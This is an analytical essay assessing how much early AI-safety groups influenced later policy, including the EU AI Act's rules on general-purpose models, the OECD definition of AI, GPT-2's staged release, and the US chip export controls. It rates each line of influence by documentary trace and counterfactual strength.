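The HLEG therefore reaches level 3, with a trace past 2023. The counterfactual case is moderate, because the Commission was going to regulate AI anyway but would probably have organised the requirements differently. The safety organisations deserve hardly any of this credit. The Act took from the guidelines a general framework of human oversight, data quality, transparency and robustness, most of which people in AI ethics and consumer protection had wanted for years.

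### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The duties for general-purpose AI models are the part of the Act closest to the safety groups' concerns, and they were added after the 2021 proposal. The Commission had sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, which left no obvious place for a model with no single purpose.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
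|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Compromise text from the Slovenian presidency of the Council | A first mention, mainly to keep such systems outside the Act unless someone gives them a covered purpose |
| May 2022 | Text from the French presidency | Duties for systems that others might put to high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | The Council's agreed position | Similar duties, with the details left to the Commission |
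| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for "foundation models", including risk reduction and documentation |
| December 2023 | Agreement between Parliament and Council | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk |

The member states' ambassadors approved the Council's text, which already covered general-purpose AI, on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore can't explain why general-purpose AI entered the Act, although *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's announcement of a 2023 discussion, describes it as having turned the EU's plans on their head and mentions criticism of the "perceived omission" of general-purpose AI. ChatGPT does help to explain why Parliament wanted much stricter duties a few months later.

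The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was among the first to ask for a change to the proposed AI Act. In August 2021 it told the European Commission that the proposal would miss systems with many possible uses. FLI kept lobbying in Brussels, while Google and Microsoft argued that the duties should fall mainly on the companies that deploy such systems. Critics of the AI industry also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a statement against leaving it out, with more than 50 signatories, including Timnit Gebru. Leading members of the European Parliament responded to FLI's pause letter, which had come out a few weeks before the AI Now statement, with a public statement calling for a global summit on AI.

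FLI has a reasonable claim to have helped. A strong claim would need evidence of what persuaded the Slovenian and French officials who wrote the first texts, such as a memo or an interview from 2021 or 2022. But this lobbying took place after 2020, and it connects the Act to the early period only in that FLI already existed then.

The early documents match the Act less closely. Recital 110 of the Act lists risks that include problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Legislators attributed this list to "international approaches", and much of its wording matches the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries published in October 2023. The clause about self-copying is almost identical, as is an odd phrase about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The list also resembles earlier documents,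 since a footnote in the HLEG's 2018 draft describes a self-improving system that loses its alignment with human values, and the Asilomar principles cover self-copying systems. But with the G7 code available, the drafters did not need the 2018 draft to write the list.

The Cambridge advice may also have influenced the Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Avin and Belfield had suggested red teaming and, in some circumstances, monitoring inputs such as hardware. But they did not propose a threshold or any duties tied to one, and by 2023 the large laboratories were already red-teaming their models.

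The Commission's 2021 proposal is the best evidence against a direct link. If Tallinn's seat, the Cambridge advice or the dispute over section 5.5 had convinced officials that general AI needed rules, the first draft of the law should have contained some trace of this. Officials had worked with the group for about two years, yet they proposed no such rules. The early documents rate level 0 as influences on the duties for general-purpose models, with a weak counterfactual case. They may still have made a few officials more receptive to FLI's arguments later in 2021.

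In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Commission President von der Leyen echoed a warning from the Center for AI Safety, a US organisation, about the "risk of extinction from AI" (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). Four years earlier, the Commission's experts could barely agree to mention such a risk. But the speech does not show that the earlier debate had changed anyone's mind, because the warning was only a few months old and she could have heard about it from a British or American official.

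### The OECD's expert group and its definition

The OECD set up its own expert group in 2018. The group had more than 50 members, including Marc Rotenberg, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare the OECD's principles. Nobody from FHI, CSER or FLI has made a well-known claim to a seat. The OECD published the list of members, so such a claim would be easy to check.

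The group's most lasting product was its definition of an AI system. In 2019 the OECD defined this as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". The Commission copied part of this definition into its 2021 proposal, but defined AI as software and added a list of techniques. Parliament dropped the list in June 2023 and moved closer to the OECD's wording. In November the OECD revised its definition, partly so that the EU could use it. The new version covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives" that infer from their input how to produce an output. Negotiators adopted this version almost word for word a month later.

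The HLEG's 2018 draft defined AI systems as those that pursue a complex goal by perceiving their environment and choosing the best action, but the OECD's definition prevailed. A common definition is more convenient for companies that sell in several countries, and that probably mattered more than the quality of either definition.

The OECD's experts clearly rate level 3, and their influence can be traced past 2023. The counterfactual case is moderate, because the Act would have needed a definition anyway but would have drawn the boundary differently. The safety organisations rate level 0, with a weak counterfactual case. Safety researchers often point out that a system can pursue objectives nobody explicitly gave it, but the definition moved closer to this view only in the 2023 revision, and the 2019 text had assumed the opposite.

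The OECD later became a place where officials heard about long-term risks. The OECD (2023) reports that its experts discussed future risks from AI on 20 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT's release, and agreed on a milestone that they thought was probably on the way to artificial general intelligence. The OECD's *Summary Expert Forum on Generative AI and AI Foresight* (2023) records that Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, gave a keynote at another of these events. This shows that the legislators and the OECD's experts were in contact, but not that either changed the other's views.

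### The United Nations

FLI had a formal role in the UN's work on digital cooperation. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a panel on the subject, chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. Its June 2019 report recommended that people should be able to explain and answer for what AI systems do, and should not leave "life and death decisions" to those systems. The UN then chose "champions" to lead discussions on how to carry out each of the panel's recommendations. The champions for AI included FLI and the governments of France and Finland.

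In his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020, Guterres announced that he would set up an advisory body on AI, but he did not appoint its 39 members until October 2023. Tallinn was a member, and so was Dignum, who in Brussels had reportedly threatened to resign over long-term risks. In September 2024 the body recommended an international scientific panel on AI, and the UN General Assembly created one in August 2025.

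FLI's work in 2019 and 2020 can be linked to a UN body that exists today, but the connection between FLI and the Roadmap is the weakest step. FLI led the discussions with two governments, and a record of what it proposed there would show whether the advisory body was its idea. Without that record, FLI's role rates level 1, because the UN officially acknowledged it.

The case that FLI made a difference here is weak, because a scientific panel on AI was a popular idea long before FLI became a champion. In 2018, President Emmanuel Macron called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, and France and Canada announced plans for one that December. France was therefore promoting the idea before it worked with FLI at the UN.

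## Did the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI change laboratories or laws?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was the source of much of Avin and Belfield's advice to Brussels. The University of Cambridge claimed that the report also changed how OpenAI released a language model in 2019. Several rules made since 2023 resemble measures in the report, though some of those measures were already old when it was published.

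### The workshop and its 26 authors

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered ways that criminals, terrorists and governments could deliberately harm people with AI that already existed or might exist within five years. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety, and it barely touched on human-level AI. This was a narrow subject for institutes that worried mainly about human extinction, but it suited officials who found superintelligence far-fetched.

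*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued mainly that AI would reduce the work an attack takes. A fraudster who researches each victim before writing an email fools more of them, but can't write many such emails. Software that did the research would remove this trade-off, so more people could attack more targets. The report applied the same reasoning to hacking, attacks with small drones, surveillance and propaganda. It left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

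The report came out of a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, chaired by Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER. On the first day participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed threats and defences in small groups. On the second day some of them voted on which defences looked useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the notes and further research, and sent it to the participants and other experts for comment. The University of Cambridge called this process "structured expert elicitation", a way of consulting experts that controls for their biases, but the report's appendix doesn't describe any such control.

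Eleven of the 26 authors worked at FHI or CSER. Three worked at OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. The authors listed themselves in order of contribution, and Clark came third.

### Recommendations and research questions

The report's four formal recommendations are very general: policy-makers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should take misuse seriously, the field should borrow good practices from subjects such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. Most of the measures people remember the report for are in a separate list of research topics, where Brundage and colleagues phrased them as questions.

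*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* called for developers to use red teaming extensively, and workshop participants considered the practice clearly valuable. But the report presented it as something the military and computer security specialists already did.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was more tentative about assessing risks before publication. It asked whether some AI research should go through such an assessment, or whether that would be premature. Its summary was firmer, citing a need to rethink norms of openness, "starting with" these assessments. It described openness as a scale from a vague description of a result to the full program and trained model with instructions. The more researchers publish, the less skill anyone needs to copy the result. Its example of work that might be too risky to publish in full was software that imitates a particular person's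 voice.

A related idea was access through a central provider, where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and customers send it requests. The developer can then limit how fast customers use the model and forbid abuse. Brundage and colleagues also gave the objections that outsiders might reconstruct a model from its answers and that a few companies would become very powerful. Some participants thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

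*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave less space to the other two measures. One was monitoring the hardware that AI needs, as inspectors monitor fissile material. The report suggested a public or semi-public database of where the world's computing resources are. The other was whistleblower protection. The report asked how it had worked in other fields and how, "if at all", it might help to prevent misuse of AI.

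### GPT-2 and the claim that OpenAI followed the report

On 14 February 2019, a year after the report, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a subject. It published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that OpenAI did this because people could use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It described the decision as an experiment and said OpenAI was not sure it was right.

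In May OpenAI began to call this "staged release". According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile four partner universities and research centres studied how people might misuse the larger versions, how to detect their output and how biased that output was. Under the standard contract, partners had to send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. In August OpenAI reserved the right to change its release plan if a partner's findings or actual misuse gave it cause.

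The University of Cambridge claimed that OpenAI had delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", but this misdescribes the report. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether risk assessments before publication would be a good idea, without recommending them, and CSER was one of several organisations behind it, as was OpenAI. Cambridge supported its claim with a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, the industry-backed body for good practice, but none from OpenAI.

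A connection is nevertheless documented. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the report's lead author now worked at OpenAI and had been "heavily involved" in the decision. Howard had helped to develop the methods behind such models and had no stake in the reputation of CSER or FHI. He recommended the report as the most thorough analysis of the subject. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis about the episode, also puts "The malicious use of AI" first in its account of what led up to the release.

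The content also matches. OpenAI published part of its work and shared the rest with selected partners, both of which were ideas in the report. The staff also cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with experience of responsible publication, as Brundage and colleagues had.

But three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Brundage, Clark and Amodei, had also helped write the report. Two more of its authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on a draft of the announcement. People tend to repeat their own opinions, so the announcement would probably have resembled the report even if writing the report had changed nobody's mind. The resemblance is therefore only weak evidence that it did.

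Two further facts are slight evidence against the report's influence. OpenAI published GPT-2's predecessor in full in June 2018, four months after the report appeared, though that model may have been too weak to worry anyone. Solaiman and colleagues did not include the 2018 report among the 82 works they cited, even though Brundage and Clark had helped write both papers.

The announcement cites OpenAI's Charter of 2018, which predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce the company's publishing. The Charter came out about two months after the report, so the report could have influenced it. But OpenAI had already considered secrecy before the workshop. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". UPI (2024) dates the email to 2 January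 2016, more than a year before the workshop. OpenAI (2024) released it during a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk.

The email is only partly evidence for a rival explanation. Sutskever was responding to *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog essay about the danger of making powerful AI available to reckless people. The essay belonged to the same debate about AI safety as Bostrom's book, so the wish to publish less may have come from safety arguments made before the 2018 report.

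OpenAI later explained the decision differently. Fortune (2025) reported that the company now thought its worries about misuse had been exaggerated, and attributed them partly to staff who expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap and wanted to practise for it. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, publicly disputed this account. The 2019 reasons are better evidence because OpenAI gave them at the time, and in 2025 it had an interest in making caution look outdated.

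A company's policy for its own model does not fit the scale of traces well, because it binds nobody else. If OpenAI counts as a body that adopted the report's ideas, the report reaches level 2, but that is generous because OpenAI staff helped write the report. There is a weak case that the report itself made a difference and a moderate case that the people around it did. AI researchers normally published their models, and OpenAI would probably have done so too if nobody on its staff had spent two years thinking about misuse.

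### What the delay achieved

OpenAI delayed the full model's release by nine months, but others could shorten the delay by training and publishing their own copies. Howard estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000 in computing, or perhaps twice that with mistakes. Students made two copies that summer. Connor Leahy in Munich decided not to publish his after talking to researchers, while a pair at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to prove that they could.

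Howard thought the delay gave people time to prepare, just as computer security researchers warn a software company before revealing a flaw. But he expected the worst misuse to come from foreign governments, which could easily afford $100,000, unlike small organisations that wanted to study or detect such text. He didn't know whether OpenAI should have released the model. Other critics accused the company of creating hype.

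Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse online, but most of them lacked the skills to carry it out, and there was little sign that anyone had done so. They admitted that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The lack of visible misuse could mean that OpenAI had been too cautious, or that its caution had worked. Willison (2024) wrote in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

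### How the publication norm spread

Other laboratories soon took similar precautions. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their news-writing model, GROVER, in stages and gave other researchers early access. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, kept some of its own models private. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a discussion about publication in March 2019 and began a joint project in June. Salesforce tried an early version of the resulting process before publishing a language model that autumn.

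The Partnership published its own recommendations for responsible publication in 2021, and CSER researchers worked on the project. The Partnership was hardly independent of the 2018 report. Its director of research, Peter Eckersley, had been the report's fifth author, and he praised OpenAI's staged release in comments to MIT Technology Review.

In March 2018 a separate group of computer scientists in the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional body, made a similar proposal, that reviewers should require authors to discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked all authors for such a statement in 2020. The group was concerned with harms such as lost privacy and lost jobs, so some rule about considering consequences before publication would probably have appeared even without the malicious-use report.

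The norm did not become firm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by researchers at Stanford, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model, because auditors chosen by the developer might hesitate to report unflattering results for fear of losing access. No such board exists. Government institutes now test some models before release, but mostly by agreement with the companies, so the problem remains. Staged release is also vulnerable to leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's study, gives the example of Stability AI, which first offered its image generator through a website and planned to release the model later. Somebody leaked the model within 12 days.

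### Safety or commerce

Most of the leading models are still closed. Brundage and colleagues warned companies in 2018 not to use concern about misuse as an excuse for secrecy that was really motivated by competition. OpenAI had a commercial motive. It concluded in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and it became harder to raise that money while giving the product away.

The two motives would lead to different behaviour once a rival publishes a comparable model. A company that withholds its model only to prevent misuse then has little reason to continue, because wrongdoers can use the rival's, whereas a company that wants to sell access still has good reason to withhold it. OpenAI acted with GPT-2 as if its motive were to prevent misuse. It considered whether others could copy each version, and eventually gave away the largest one.

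OpenAI behaved in the second way with GPT-3, selling access through a central service from June 2020. It said that the service would pay for research, that few people had computers big enough to run the model, and that the company could respond to misuse. In 2022 other groups released models of about the same size, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed. In 2023 it withheld the technical details of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time.

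So safety explains much of why companies test models and restrict early access, but commerce better explains why they never publish most of their models. Central access was already common for commercial AI services in 2018, as the report mentioned. The report's influence on this practice therefore rates level 0, and the case that companies would have acted differently without it is weak. Misuse is still a concern, however. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open language models since GPT-2, after trying to train one of them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. This is a fairly exact example of assessing risk before publication.

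### Two papers between the report and the rules

If the report influenced later laws, it did so through people who carried its ideas forward. Many of the same people wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in April 2020, with Brundage and Avin again listed first. They recommended outside audits, red teaming, sharing information about incidents, and better measurement of the computing power that AI projects use. Unlike most of the measures in the 2018 report, these were actual recommendations.

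The University of Oxford credited this paper to OpenAI and to FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage", although the university's staff table shows that he had left in August 2018. It also said that OpenAI had promised to adopt several of the recommendations, but OpenAI's own staff had led the work.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors, including Avin and Brundage, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report them to the government, and powers to enforce both. Some of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. That month seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models.

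The table compares each idea in the 2018 report with the later rule most like it. An idea can reach a rule through another paper by the same authors, but that paper's citation of the report does not raise the level.

| Idea in 2018 | Closest later rule | Possible carriers | Independent sources | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Executive Order 14110: reports on red-team tests of the largest models | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*; companies' promises of July 2023 | Military and cybersecurity practice | Level 0, weak |
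| Red teaming | AI Act, Article 55: adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | HLEG guidelines of 2019; G7 code of 2023 | The same | Level 2 in the guidelines, not traced to the Act; weak |
| Risk assessment before publication | SB 53: a published summary of catastrophic-risk assessments when a large developer deploys a new frontier model | Partnership on AI; *Frontier AI Regulation* | Biotechnology, computer security, the ACM group | Level 0, weak |
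| Access through a central provider | None | None needed | Commercial practice | Level 0, weak |
| Monitoring of hardware | Executive Order 14110: reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Both papers | Nuclear inspections, export controls | Level 0; weak for the report, moderate for the 2023 paper |
| Protection of whistleblowers | SB 53: protection for employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk | California's expert report of 2025 | Employment law | Level 0, weak |

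Official documents do cite the 2018 report. The Lords report does so in a footnote, and Cambridge's other example is a paper on AI standards from a programme that the US Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency led with private companies. These citations put the 2018 report at level 1 in general, but neither leads to a rule in the table.

Of the report's recommendations, red teaming most closely matches the wording of later policy, but the evidence that the report influenced that policy is among the weakest. Armed forces and security firms had used red teaming for decades, and Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. By 2023 companies had already promised to do it, so a regulator only had to make it mandatory. The European experts' footnote is evidence of the report's reach only up to 2019.

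California's rule on whistleblowers has a more recent cause and did not depend on the 2018 report's question about how such protection had worked elsewhere. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares from departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it. Current and former employees of AI companies then published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Legislators had already put similar protection into SB 1047, and the state's expert report recommended it again.

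No law required developers to keep their models closed. Biden's order only asked the Commerce Department to study models that anyone can download, and in July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting them for now.

The rule on computing power is harder to explain without the safety groups. Biden's order required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and power, much like the database that Brundage and colleagues had imagined. Few people outside AI safety and arms control were thinking about counting AI hardware in 2018. The order also covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a figure that *Frontier AI Regulation* had given as an example less than four months before. It was a round number somewhat above the largest training runs of the time, so the order's drafters could have chosen it themselves or heard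 it from a company. The case that the 2023 paper influenced the rule is therefore moderate. The case for the 2018 report is weak, since it had no threshold and only raised the question of whether monitoring was feasible. The number outlasted the order, since SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model.

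## How much influence ran through people, money and new institutions?

By 2020, two of the malicious-use report's 26 authors, Helen Toner and Carrick Flynn, worked at a new think tank in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Other people from the same circle later joined the White House, the RAND Corporation and the British government. The letters and submissions may therefore have mattered less than the people who learned the subject while writing them. Careers like these illustrate that explanation, which is plausible but hard to prove.

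### What the money founded

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed about $115 million to AI risk between 2015 and 2020, by Oxford's count. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and CSET $55 million in January 2019. Those two grants make up about three quarters of the total, if it includes both in full.

Little of this money went to Oxford, but work done there supplied some of the reasons for spending it. According to the University of Oxford, the head of Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that *Superintelligence* had helped convince him that AI risk was important. In 2020 a programme officer sent the university a testimonial that called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". The 2016 statement is better evidence because he wrote it four years earlier and for his own readers, not for the university. There is a moderate case that the book increased the funding, though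 others were making similar arguments to him at the time.

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that people in defence and intelligence respected him and that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It also listed preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community" as one of CSET's goals. Placing people in government was therefore an open aim from the start.

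Open Philanthropy thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which could lead to accidents and arms races, and it hoped CSET would make them more careful. It also feared that CSET might lead to harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI too early.

CSET had other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity. But Open Philanthropy remained by far the largest donor. It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, which brought its total to about $102 million.

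GovAI, FHI's centre for AI governance, was much smaller. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran these grants, described it as a place both for research and for finding and training able people. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, he explained that he funded training because he was unsure whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for example by moving AI development to countries with lower safety standards. When a funder can't tell which policies are good, it makes some sense to pay for people who might work it out later. Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* describes scholarships with the same purpose.

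This also makes the strategy hard to evaluate. Funders who want thoughtful people in government have no particular law whose passage they can check, and they can count almost any appointment as a success.

CSET's influence was already hard to measure in its first year. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, looked at the AI principles that the Defense Innovation Board wrote for the Pentagon in 2019. Its paper *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* notes that the supporting documents list two CSET members as consultants, but Founders Pledge found no in-depth analysis of what CSET had contributed. That is level 0, with a weak counterfactual case. Founders Pledge recommended CSET anyway, partly because it trusted Open Philanthropy's research on the organisation, so its recommendation was not an independent second opinion.

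### Replaceability

An official's appointment is evidence of influence only if someone else in the same post would have acted differently. Suppose a White House adviser hired from CSET writes a rule that the president already wants. If she had stayed at CSET, the White House would have hired someone else, who would probably have written much the same rule, so her counterfactual influence is close to zero.

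Anyone who credits a grant with her influence also has to ask whether she needed the grant to get the job. Write $a_1$ for the chance that she gets the post with the grant and $a_0$ for the chance without it. Write $q_1$ for the chance of the policy if she holds the post and $q_0$ for the chance if the likely alternative does. If the grant works only through her appointment, then

$$\text{influence of the grant} = (a_1 - a_0)(q_1 - q_0)$$

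To use invented numbers, if a grant raises someone's chance of getting a post from 30% to 50%, and having her in the post raises the chance of a policy from 60% to 80%, then the grant adds only 4 percentage points to the chance of the policy. Both differences have to be large for the grant to matter much. They are often small for the most impressive people, since someone who has already run an intelligence research agency probably doesn't need a grant to get a senior job.

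The formula can also understate an institution's influence, which can be greater than that of any of its alumni. If the runner-up for the post also came from CSET, or had learned about the subject from its papers, replacing the person appointed would change little, but removing CSET would change both candidates.

The best evidence that a person influenced a policy would be a record of a dispute in which she took an unusual position and won. It would also help to know who else was considered for her job, whether the policy changed when she arrived or left, and whether a similar office without such a person behaved differently.

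Muehlhauser's favourite example shows what a good trace looks like. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force for which Ash Carter and others wrote a study of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Carter and his co-authors presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter then helped draft the law under which the US paid to dismantle thousands of warheads. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on him. All of this is on record, so the study reaches level 3. But Muehlhauser also cites Carter's recollection that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so the case that the study changed the outcome is only moderate.

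None of the AI cases has such a complete record. The table lists the people whose careers fit the idea best.

| Person | Post by 2020 | Later post | Link to a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA, then of CSET | White House, 2021–22; chief executive of RAND from July 2022 | Planned the chip export controls with Chhabra |
| Tarun Chhabra | Fellow at Brookings and CSET | Senior director at the National Security Council | Planned the chip export controls with Matheny |
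| Ben Buchanan | Lecturer at Georgetown and fellow at CSET | National Security Council; White House special adviser for AI | Named in the press as an architect of the chip controls |
| Saif Khan | Researcher at CSET | National Security Council; Commerce Department | Wrote CSET's papers on chips before joining the government |
| Jeff Alstott | Programme manager at IARPA | White House; RAND | Wrote a licensing proposal and testimony that resembles Executive Order 14110 |
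| Jess Whittlestone | Researcher at CFI | Head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advised British officials before the Bletchley summit |
| Jade Leung | Researcher at GovAI | OpenAI; chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute | Led technical work at the institute after ministers had created it |

### CSET and the chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for training AI, and of the equipment and expertise for making them. The restrictions can't have been a response to ChatGPT, which came out 54 days later.

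CSET had been studying the subject for more than two years. In April 2020 Khan and Flynn published a paper on how democracies could keep China dependent on them for advanced chips, and CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* still cited it two years later. Flynn is the clearest connection to the early safety groups, because he had also written about superintelligence and public policy with Nick Bostrom and Allan Dafoe. Khan later described the existing restrictions and proposed policy. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), which CSET published in the month President Biden took office, included a section on the security benefits of China's dependence.

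Khan then joined the government. According to his biography at IFP, a think tank where he now works, he handled semiconductor policy at the National Security Council and later advised the Commerce Secretary. This work closely matched what he had studied. Semiconductor supply chains were an obscure subject in 2019, and he might not have become an expert on them without CSET.

WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* provides the best evidence about who started the rule. About six months before the announcement, Chhabra and Matheny had breakfast with Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, and told him they were planning something big and would need his help. The story probably came from Estevez, whom WIRED interviewed, and he had little reason to give the White House credit for a rule his own bureau issued. This account suggests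 that the initiative came from Chhabra and Matheny, both former CSET staff, but it doesn't show that they got the idea at CSET.

Critics go further, and Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) sees "every indication" that CSET carefully directed the rule. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give priority to AI risk.) The article bases this on the officials' careers and their earlier writings and statements. Some admirers of CSET make almost the same claim, and ChinaTalk's *CSET* credits the organization's research with having "transformed" the debate about chip controls. Neither the critics nor the admirers saw the rule being drafted, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

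The rule also had powerful supporters who had never worked at CSET. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, an architect of the controls. In September 2022 Sullivan said that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China, and an adviser who believed that would have looked for staff who could write such a rule. Estevez had his own reasons. He told WIRED that after decades at the Defense Department he knew AI was the future of warfare, and he thought military planners would want China to lag whether or not AI was about to reach a turning point.

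The policy also had precedents. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) described controls already in force, and the Trump administration had cut off the Chinese company Huawei from many chips. *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2022) compared the new rules to the Huawei measures but called the new rules much broader. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, recommended that the United States work with Japan and the Netherlands to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission is only partly an independent source, since Matheny was one of its members.

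The rule also departed from CSET's plan for "multilateral controls" on equipment and advanced chips, which allies would impose together. The White House first asked Japan and the Netherlands to join, but announced the controls alone when they did not agree quickly. Khan and Flynn had also wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chips, which gives exporters leverage only while they still have something to withhold. The resemblance is good evidence that the same people were thinking about the same tools, but not that officials copied the paper.

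Chip companies didn't ask for the rule, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, was "caught off guard", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). This rules out the chip industry as the source of the policy and makes the influence of individual officials more plausible, since a small group could plan it without much outside lobbying.

Matheny's departure partly tests whether he was replaceable. He left for RAND in July 2022, three months before the announcement, and his colleagues finished the rule without him, so he was replaceable at least by then. But those colleagues included Chhabra, another CSET alumnus, and Brookings' *Global China* (2022) lists him as the government's speaker on technology competition a week before the rule came out. Because other CSET alumni remained, Matheny's departure provides little evidence about what would have happened without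 CSET.

The change of president shows that the people in charge clearly affect this policy. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes the second Trump administration as less aggressive than Biden's and calls its approach to AI chips a reversal. In August 2025, Trump expected Nvidia's chief executive to visit him to ask about selling China a weaker version of a new chip. But the relevant comparison is between Chhabra and another Biden appointee, and replacing the president changes far more than that.

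If CSET did cause the rule, it isn't clear that the rule served Open Philanthropy's goals. Open Philanthropy's staff had warned that chasing technological superiority could make AI more dangerous, and Sullivan justified the controls as a way to stay ahead. Someone worried about AI safety could still support them, because a larger lead might give the leading country time to be careful. But the public case for the rule was about Chinese weapons and surveillance, and an official with no interest in AI safety could have made the same case.

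CSET's founding reaches level 3 through its staff, and its influence can be traced past 2023, since officials tightened the controls in October of that year. There is a moderate case that CSET's founding affected the rule's timing and breadth, because former CSET staff took the initiative and CSET had trained the chip specialist. The case that some tougher control on chips depended on CSET is weak, because Sullivan and the Defense Department would probably have wanted one anyway.

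### RAND and the executive order

RAND has advised the US government since the 1940s. After Matheny took over, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* documented both grants in October 2023. The grants funded work that began more than three years after the pre-2020 period ended, so they can't count as early efforts, although Matheny connects them to that period.

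Jeff Alstott of RAND had worked with Matheny in the White House. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the document was not yet final. Politico documented this attempt to influence Congress, but Congress has not created a licensing regime.

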